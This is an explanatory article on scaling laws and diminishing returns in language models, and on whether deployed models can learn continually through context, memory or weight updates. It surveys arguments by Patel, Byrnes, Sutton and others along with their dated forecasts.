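# Diminishing returns in language models and agents, and continual learning in deployed models

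## How models are trained and deployed, and what the two questions ask

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which use a model to work through a task in many steps. People who build and study these systems disagree about two questions. The first is whether the models are close to the point where more effort improves them only slightly. The second is whether a model can learn from its work once it is in use, as a new employee learns the habits of an office.

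### From pretraining to release

How a model responds to a given text depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Even a small model has about a billion of them. Training runs in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the work behind the model. The training of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easier to follow from start to finish because the institute published both the training data and the details of the training.

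In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. For OLMo 2 the collection came to 22.4 terabytes, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training then shifts the weights a little so that the token that did come next would have received a higher one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of learning in language models, write the average error as

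$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, having seen all the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one in ten the loss would be 2.30. When researchers work out this number on text the model has not seen, they call it the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes out of this one process.

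After pretraining, a model can continue a text, but as Chen and colleagues note, it is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. Later stages of training teach it these skills with far less data. OLMo 2 went through "mid-training" on 5.14 terabytes of better text, then trained on 939,000 examples of requests with good answers, and then on 378,000 comparisons between a preferred answer and a worse one. Mid-training has become common for models that write software. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several leading coding models whose developers used hundreds of billions of tokens for this stage, mostly from long documents and material about agents' work.

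The last stage of OLMo 2's training was reinforcement learning (RL) on about 29,900 tasks, mainly mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. In other versions of RL, the score comes from a second model trained on human preferences. Some methods also limit how much a single update can change the probability of any output, so that one lucky attempt does not change the model too much. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful and honest assistants.

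Each training stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retraced this process for the smallest OLMo 2 model. The researchers downloaded the weights that the institute had saved at step 1,907,359, the end of pretraining, and ran mid-training from there. They then started each later stage from the file that the previous one had produced.

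At release the developer stops this process, and the weights normally stay as they are. The same software could keep adjusting the weights after every customer's request, but developers ordinarily don't run it that way, partly because of cost. Chen and colleagues call it impractical to repeat pretraining whenever knowledge needs an update. As a result, a model's built-in knowledge has an end date. *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives that model's end date as April 2026, about five months before its release. News from that summer could reach the model only as text supplied by a person or a program.

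### What can still vary after release

Such text goes in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. GPT-6 Astra's window holds a million tokens. How much of a long window a model can use depends on its training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute's next family of models, which gained a window of about 65,000 tokens only after an extra training stage of 50 to 100 billion tokens aimed at long texts. A developer can change the text in the window without changing the weights. The same is true of changing which tools the model may call or what stored text the software can fetch for it, and of letting the model use more computing power on an answer, for example for longer reasoning.

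An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and seeing the results, until a task is done. If the task is to prepare an invoice, for example, ordinary software places the request and a list of tools in the context window. The model writes an action, such as opening a client's file. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the window, then runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a finished invoice. The weights don't change during the task, so anything the agent has found exists only in the window or in files it has written.

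### Four claims behind "diminishing returns"

In economics, returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. In AI, the phrase "diminishing returns" doesn't specify which input or which gain the speaker means. In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, Lang complained that people who say "scaling breaks down" may mean several very different things. There are four claims to separate here.

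**Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the last one did.** This is normal for a scaling law, a formula fitted to show how loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. Suppose every tenfold increase removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, which is the loss above the minimum that remains because text is partly unpredictable. If the avoidable loss starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. The gains are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, while the cost rises tenfold each time. A series of training runs on the same kind of data, each with ten times the computing power of the last, is enough to show the pattern. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the well-known graphs in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws have logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes shrinking gains look like steady progress. Hardly anyone disputes that returns diminish.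 In a comment under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), the writer Gwern said that developers had used these same curves to plan their models: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start."

**Results fall below the fitted scaling law.** According to *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on Gwern's website, this is the core of the complaint. The evidence for it would be a large training run whose loss was clearly higher than smaller runs had forecast. One such miss would be weak evidence. Lang suggested that a scaling line can seem to bend because someone forgot to subtract the unavoidable part of the loss, though a reply in the same thread objected that published fits usually include it. Another reply noted that a bend often means only that someone chose a training setting badly. A persuasive case would need several large runs that missed in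 the same direction after careful tuning.

**Ability grows more slowly per year.** Here the gain is performance on tasks, and the input is a year of everything the industry does. Evidence for this would be a score on a common scale that rises by fewer points a year than it used to. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single ability score. But the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, points out that the best ECI score began to climb about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

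**Extra ability adds little economic value.** In one case on Lang's list, performance improves with scale, but so slowly that the money would do more good elsewhere. This would show up as test scores that keep rising while the hours saved, or the prices customers will pay, barely change. Value need not rise in proportion to ability. If the invoice assistant gets one invoice in twenty wrong, someone has to check them all. Improving to one in thirty saves almost no labour, but at one in ten thousand the firm might stop checking.

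The claim about loss per unit of computing power is often true while the one about ability per year is false. A lab can make up for the smaller gain from each increase in computing power by increasing it fast enough, or by finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data over that period was worth as much as 12 times the computing power, and better model recipes were worth 3.7 times. Their largest runs were tiny compared with those for a commercial model, so the exact multiples may not hold for commercial models.

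Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published loss has dropped about seven times faster per year since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The gain from each tenfold increase in computing power could still be shrinking, since one year can bring more computing power, or better methods, than the year before.

Ability can also rise without any change in pretraining loss, because that loss doesn't measure what RL adds afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their ability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to RL. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports a related problem on a smaller scale, where a measure of prediction error taken before the final training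 stages did not reliably predict which model would do best after them.

Conversely, if labs stopped buying more computing power and ran out of better methods, ability would level off even though the scaling law still held exactly.

### Three senses of learning after release

On Monday, a firm's bookkeeper corrects its invoice assistant, explaining that one client wants the purchase-order number at the top of the page and the day written before the month. On Friday, the firm has another invoice to send to that client. How the assistant formats it depends on whether and where the system stored Monday's correction.

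The correction may exist only in the context window. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by what is in the window, with no change to the weights. It happens because every prediction depends on the text so far, which now includes the correction. The assistant therefore gets the format right for the rest of Monday's session. If Friday's work starts in a new session with an empty window, the assistant makes the original mistake again. It would do better only if the firm had kept the old session open and the correction still fitted in the window.

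The software may instead have saved a note. A memory feature stores text from past sessions and later puts some of it back into the context window. On Friday the assistant would then start with a line saying how this client wants its invoices, which it could use through in-context learning. This works if the software saved the right note and retrieved it at the right time, and if the model applies it only where it is relevant. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay that expects this approach to improve steadily, reports that earlier models tended to bring up irrelevant notes and that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 still did. With invoices, this error would mean using one client's format on another client's bill.

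The third possibility is that somebody trained the model on the correction between Monday and Friday, which changed its weights. The assistant could then produce the right format without a note in its input. The training might alter all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. It might also damage earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Changes to the weights can also be temporary. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) experimentally compares eight methods, one of which adjusts the weights while the model reads an input and resets them before the next. An assistant built that way would start Friday without any of Monday's weight changes.

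Continual learning means getting better through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. Researchers differ on whether the weights have to change for the term to apply. Chen and colleagues' survey uses the traditional definition, in which a model is trained on a series of tasks and should still perform as well on the earlier ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* instead defines it by whether competence increases as the world changes, including through an edited prompt or an external memory. A well-kept file of client notes could count under this definition but not under the traditional one, because the file leaves the model itself unchanged.

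The same paper distinguishes kinds of change that require different things of a learner. If the client switches to a new format in the spring, the assistant has to drop one rule and leave everything else alone. If invoicing practice drifts slowly over the years, the assistant should keep whatever stays useful and ignore the quirks of any one year. Another kind of change comes from the assistant's own actions. For example, an invoice it sent on Wednesday is part of the situation it faces on Friday.

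### Why the two questions are connected

*Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers often put continual learning first when asked what AI still lacks to reach general human ability. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also gave the lack of continual learning as his first reason for expecting AI to reach that level later than many people at the leading labs do. The argument has two premises. The first is that most jobs depend on things a worker learns by doing them, such as what each client wants and which shortcuts cause trouble later. The second is that current methods cannot give a model that kind of learning. If both are true, new models could improve on every benchmark as fast as ever and still be of limited use in most workplaces, so the extra ability would add little economic value. The argument fails if much valuable work needs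 little learning on the job, or if a long context window and a good set of notes can supply what the work needs.

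## Arguments that the current approach will stall, and the replies to them

Most people who argue that the current approach will stall accept that the models are already impressive. But they think a system that does nearly all its learning before release will keep running into work it can't do, however well it scores on tests. Some of their premises can be tested by running a model and counting its mistakes. Others are analogies, or guesses about why companies behave as they do.

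### Models that cannot be coached

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that current language models can do many of the subtasks in most white-collar jobs but can't do the whole job. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.) His premises are that most jobs depend on learning by doing and that current methods can't give a model such learning. He draws on his own experience. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy podcast transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, although these were short tasks with text going in and text coming out, which should have suited a language model best. It bothered him more that the tools didn't improve, while his human editors had become very good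 by noticing small things over time. He says a user can't give a model high-level feedback and can only keep rewriting its instructions.

Patel compares the user to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and has the next student play from the notes. He says no set of notes would ever be good enough. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. But the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate such work within five years.

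Patel also reported an experience that weakens his second premise. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote one and showed the model the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model could use the correction, but lost it when the session ended. He also found automatic summaries of long sessions unsatisfactory, because when a summary left out the reason for an improvement he had worked out with the coding agent Claude Code, the agent would undo it.

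Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought this looked like a shortage of effort. He argued that if a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to make the model useful, a user can start every session with a collection of them. A programmer can likewise write the reason for an improvement into the code, where the agent will see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz also argued that employers put years into training people, while hardly anyone had put comparable work into training one AI tool for one position.

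Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, disputed the claim that RL is unlike human learning. He argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that RL could do the same with feedback from colleagues and a model's own checks. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he called these differences of degree and said both were shrinking. He also thought that models were failing at most useful tasks for some other reason, such as being confused or being poor agents.

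Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel on his blog, Interconnects. Lambert agreed that language models will never learn as people do but thought this didn't matter, just as aircraft designers don't need to copy birds. He saw the missing piece as a systems problem, since nobody had gathered everything relevant to their job in a form a model could read. One model estimated that all his blog posts came to about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some context windows, but he had never tried giving them all to a model. He conceded that the models of the time were hopeless at continual learning without memory features, but he expected larger windows, better retrieval and more computing power to produce something that users couldn't tell apart from it.

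*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests using reinforcement learning to train models to keep good notes. Training would reward notes that help in later sessions and penalise length, so that the notes always stay within the context window. The paper reports no experiment, and it warns that the model might drift towards notes so dense that people struggle to read them.

According to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, he thinks that long context can't solve long-term intelligence, and that agents also need memory, consolidation and a way not to forget.

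Anyone can test whether notes carry a skill from one session to the next by giving an agent a series of related tasks with and without its notes. The saxophone comparison doesn't settle the question, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, whereas most of a transcript editor's work is already text. Patel's case is stronger for an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys, which is harder to put into words than the rest of the job but easier than playing an instrument. His figure of a quarter is a judgement that he doesn't support with a calculation.

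### Skills that labs train in one at a time

Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that sold labs practice environments, in which models rehearse particular skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argued that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't near if they won't. People, he noted, don't need a special training phase for every program they might one day use.

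Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. Patel answered that doing so wouldn't be worthwhile, because a lab would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides, another for its next small task, and so on through the hundred things a worker does in a day.

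This argument assumes that models generalise worse than people. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that they generalise far worse. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he agreed with Patel about continual learning. *Large language models are general but not that general* argues that a typical person has read vastly less text and rehearsed far less in simulated environments than a model, yet can handle a wider range of tasks. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, saw current training as a large-scale return of the "expert systems" era, when companies paid specialists to write down their reasoning as rules. Companies now pay specialists to produce worked examples and train the model to copy them.

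This premise is also empirical, but it is harder to test than the one about notes. A fair comparison would have to count a person's whole childhood as training. It would also need tasks that the developer had never trained the model on, and outsiders usually don't know which tasks those are.

Patel's inference from the labs' spending is weaker. He infers from their purchases of practice environments that they expect poor generalisation, but a lab that expected good on-the-job learning in three years might still buy them to win customers this year. It is also more efficient to teach a model Excel once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools, but replied that people underrate how much of any job is specific to one company.

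Patel was harsher about another reply, that labs need this clumsy training only until it produces an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make machines learn. He compared it to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. By November 2026 he had moved much closer to the view he had criticized.

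Long tasks are also harder to train on. In his June essay Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small firm's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He thought progress would be slow partly because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done well, so each attempt uses a lot of computing power and yields little feedback. Mowshowitz answered that a tax return breaks down into small steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a form. A program or a person can check most of these steps within minutes.

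### Inputs that run short

Patel also argues for diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. He doesn't think this growth can continue past the end of the decade, because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that can go into training. After about 2030 progress would have to come mainly from better methods, and he expects the easy ones to be gone by then. On this view, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is fairly high until 2030 and then drops sharply.

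In the December essay he added that RL had no public scaling law comparable to the one for pretraining. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, pieced together from OpenAI's published charts, that RL computing power would have to grow about a million-fold to produce an improvement like that between two GPT generations. Ord had little public data, so his estimate is more useful as a measure of how much computing power one method appeared to need in 2025 than as evidence of a limit on RL in general.

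Even if continual learning succeeds, it might bring diminishing returns as more copies of a model work and share what they learn. Patel imagines a lab that deploys AI consultants. The first thousand learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth will see much that the others missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law. As an invented example, if a thousand copies leave 100 kinds of mistake, and every tenfold increase in copies removes a fifth of those that remain, then ten thousand copies would leave 80, a hundred thousand 64, and a million 51. The first 9,000 extra copies would remove 20 kinds of mistake, while the last 900,000 would remove 13.

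This is a conjecture, since no company has published such a curve. It also applies only to lessons that are useful everywhere. What an assistant learns about one client's invoices doesn't help other firms, but it helps that client just as much whether the assistant is the tenth copy or the millionth. Patel used the conjecture more narrowly, to explain why the first lab with continual learning wouldn't pull far ahead of its competitors.

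### A world larger than any model

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, they base their argument on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. By this argument, an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and an approximation that suits one time and place goes wrong in another, so the agent has to keep updating it, which a model with fixed weights can't do. Sutton and Javed also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", which fits the same reasoning because a simulator is also less complex than the world.

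It is hard to deny that the world contains more than any model can hold, but it is unclear how often a model needs updating and where the update has to go. Developers already provide updates by releasing new models, and one commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that labs train a new one every couple of months. Text in the context window can supply more recent information, such as this week's prices. Neither new models nor added context helps much with knowledge that is private to one firm, changes quickly and is too extensive to write down, so the argument is strongest there. Researchers could measure how much paid work depends on such knowledge.

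Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from continual backpropagation, his group's method. So he is pessimistic about frozen language models but very optimistic about machines that learn.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a middle position in October 2025. According to the publication Transformer, he expected a major update to the algorithms behind language models and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers from solving continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system that learned at a human level would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. Liu said early in 2026 that nobody had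 demonstrated this.

### Imitating a learner is different from learning

Steven Byrnes makes the most technical of these arguments in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He uses "real" continual learning to mean the kind of learning done by AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned board games by playing millions of games against itself. Such a system has a procedure for choosing the next action and a rule that permanently changes its weights so that later actions are better. It can start from random weights and reach expert level without copying an expert.

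Byrnes then imagines a program of this sort learning the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice, starting with random moves. Researchers record the whole history and train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each next move in the record. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing by predicting its own next moves. Byrnes asks whether it could keep improving as the original program did.

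He thinks not. The original improved because a specific rule repeatedly changed its weights. The frozen transformer has only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while reading, and would have to use them to reproduce everything those weight changes did. An ideal imitator that searched every possible program would eventually find the original learning algorithm, but training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform and finds the closest match.

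A language model can imitate a person both before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes argues that it can't imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field that is absent from its training data. He concludes that a longer context window won't be enough. He doesn't believe a model could criticise a wholly new science and build on it just because a giant textbook on the subject was in its context window.

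Byrnes allows that what a model does in its context window can resemble a small number of weight updates. He also mentions an experiment that seems to count against his view. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the histories of RL agents and found that it then improved at new tasks without any change to its weights. Byrnes is reluctant to take the result at face value because the tasks were simple, which leaves open whether the same thing could happen over a million steps.

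Byrnes's conclusion is also narrower than some readers thought. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten took him to have shown that RL can't turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. Another pointed out that Byrnes says he believes something like this but leaves it out of his argument. When a reader suggested letting a model learn something in its context window and then training it on the result, Byrnes answered that the learning would come from the training code rather than from imitation. His argument therefore doesn't rule out continual learning through weight updates, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that this may be closer than people assume.

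Most office work also requires less than Byrnes has in mind. A reader described an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up later. Byrnes replied that he doesn't mind what anyone calls this, but it isn't what he means by real continual learning. Yet much of what an employee learns in the first month is simple information like this. His argument is strongest against the hope that frozen models will create new sciences on their own, and much weaker against Lambert's claim that good records can make an assistant useful.

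### If the field needs a new paradigm

Suppose the critics are right and language models can't get there. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that this tells us little about how long AGI will take. He lists the big steps so far, including modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, and applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. One way to write it is

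$$P(\text{successor within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

where T is the number of years since the last advance of that size. The transformer was nine years old in 2026. This gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For something as big as deep learning, then sixteen years old, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five. A quarter is a large enough chance, Alexander says, that nobody should use the need for a new paradigm as a reason to ignore AGI. He expects the real wait to be shorter, since the field has more researchers than ever and AI is beginning to help them.

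The same formula gives a 25% chance that an advance on the scale of the transformer will take more than 27 years. The formula uses no information about AI except a date, and it doesn't predict whether the next big advance will be the one that fixes learning.

Alexander also argues, independently of the formula, that labs don't pursue new paradigms while the old one still turns more computing power into better results. If that ever stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while labs tried ideas they had already set aside, and then progress at the old pace. Readers of his blog suggested a commercial reason why labs haven't put continual learning into products. Each customer would need its own copy of the model, and would have to start over whenever the developer released a better one. If they are right, its absence from products is weak evidence that it is technically out of reach. The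 estimate of "a few months" is the weakest part of Alexander's argument. His own list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although labs in that period had far less money and computing power than today's.

### Dated predictions, and opinion since September 2026

Several people in this dispute have put dates on continual learning.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
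| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Mowshowitz | 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Lambert, on Interconnects | 2025 | Better use of context that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Sholto Douglas, in Transformer | By January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |

Douglas is a researcher at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Amodei didn't say what the evidence was. The word "satisfying" makes Douglas's forecast hard to score. In December 2025 Patel predicted that labs would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that it would count as progress but fall well short of human learning.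 Douglas and Patel could both see the same product as confirming their forecasts.

In a November 24 discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel stood by his argument that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He called it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) brings forward his forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Until recently he had put it most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His reason is the speed of progress in fields where a program can check the answer, and what that implies for AI research itself. He thinks AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple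 of years, or even a couple of months. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had used similar reasoning against him in 2025, saying that once AI speeds up research, an invention that would have come in 2032 may come in 2028. On this view, models that learn badly on the job could still help to find a method that learns well.

Lambert's view moved in the opposite direction. In an October essay, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. Lambert, who called continual learning a distraction, is now more doubtful about superintelligence than the writer who called it a huge bottleneck, who now has the shorter forecast. How soon AI will surpass people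 has turned out to be a separate question from whether a model can learn on the job.

Hassabis's forecast has shortened as well. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and within two to three years in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He evidently expects his field to solve continual learning soon.

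Forecasts like these are limited evidence. Amodei and Douglas may have seen experiments that Anthropic hasn't published, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also work for a company that gains if people believe them. Sutton, Javed and Sutskever run companies too, and Oak Lab exists to pursue the alternative its founders recommend. A change of mind probably deserves more weight than a repeated opinion, and Patel's went against a position he had defended publicly for over a year. But he has said he isn't an AI researcher, and his new argument still has to be judged on its merits.

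Informed people can also disagree widely about much the same evidence. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in late November. They agreed on more than their host had expected, but their forecasts were far apart. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. A firm that wants to know whether its invoice assistant will remember a correction can test the assistant, and would learn very little from averaging these forecasts.

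## Training experiments: what more data, computing power and reasoning time buy

Researchers can measure part of what the forecasters disagree about by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text and seeing how much each increase helps. Nobody can afford to do this repeatedly at the largest scale, so they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and check the curve against a bigger model.

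### How researchers fit a scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. For computing power the fit was

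$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training and C_c is a fitted constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89, a cut of 11%. Doubling the number of weights cuts it by about 5%. The model's shape, meaning its depth and width, hardly mattered. The team saw no bend at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten somewhere before the loss reached zero.

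They also wrongly advised that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers took a similar approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, ran similar experiments on more than 400 models of up to 16 billion weights. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it during training, and the result is best if it reaches its lowest point about when the text runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, so the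 losses they measured partway through were worse than those of a short run with its own schedule would have been. That made training on less text look less effective than it was. Another difference, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is that Kaplan's team did not count the embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers the network can use, while Hoffmann's team counted every weight.

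Hoffmann's team then tested their advice. Their curves predicted that, with the computing power used to train Gopher, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times as much text would do better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it scored more than seven points higher. In one of the team's three sets of experiments, the largest training run had used about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's computing power, so the advice held over a long extrapolation. But the comparison was a better test of how to divide computing power between model size and training text than of whether the loss would stay on the curve at much larger scales.

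### The 2022 formula, with numbers

One of the team's three methods was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- L is the predicted pretraining loss.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the unavoidable loss, which even a perfect predictor would have.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
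- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. B and β do the same jobs there.

The team's published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the weights and ten times the text need a hundred times the computing power. Starting from a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives:

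| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase removes about half of the remaining avoidable loss. The first lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06.

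The formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between weights and text. For a given number of operations, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to that number raised to the power β/(α + β). With these values the exponent is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 at which weights and text would grow at the same rate.

The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading each dot's position and converting its colour back into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly, mostly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest of the error arose because the 2022 team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The original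 formula implied about 70 tokens for every weight, whereas the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio the 2022 team had used for Chinchilla.

The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The unrounded versions give losses of 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85 for the three models in the table, so the second hundredfold increase reduces the loss by a little less than half as much as the first. Returns diminish at much the same rate under both fits, but the estimate of how much improvement is left changes more. At Chinchilla's size, the avoidable loss is 0.25 with the old constants and 0.16 with the new ones. Any argument that models are nearly as good at prediction as they can be depends on E, and the two fits give different values for it despite using largely the same runs.

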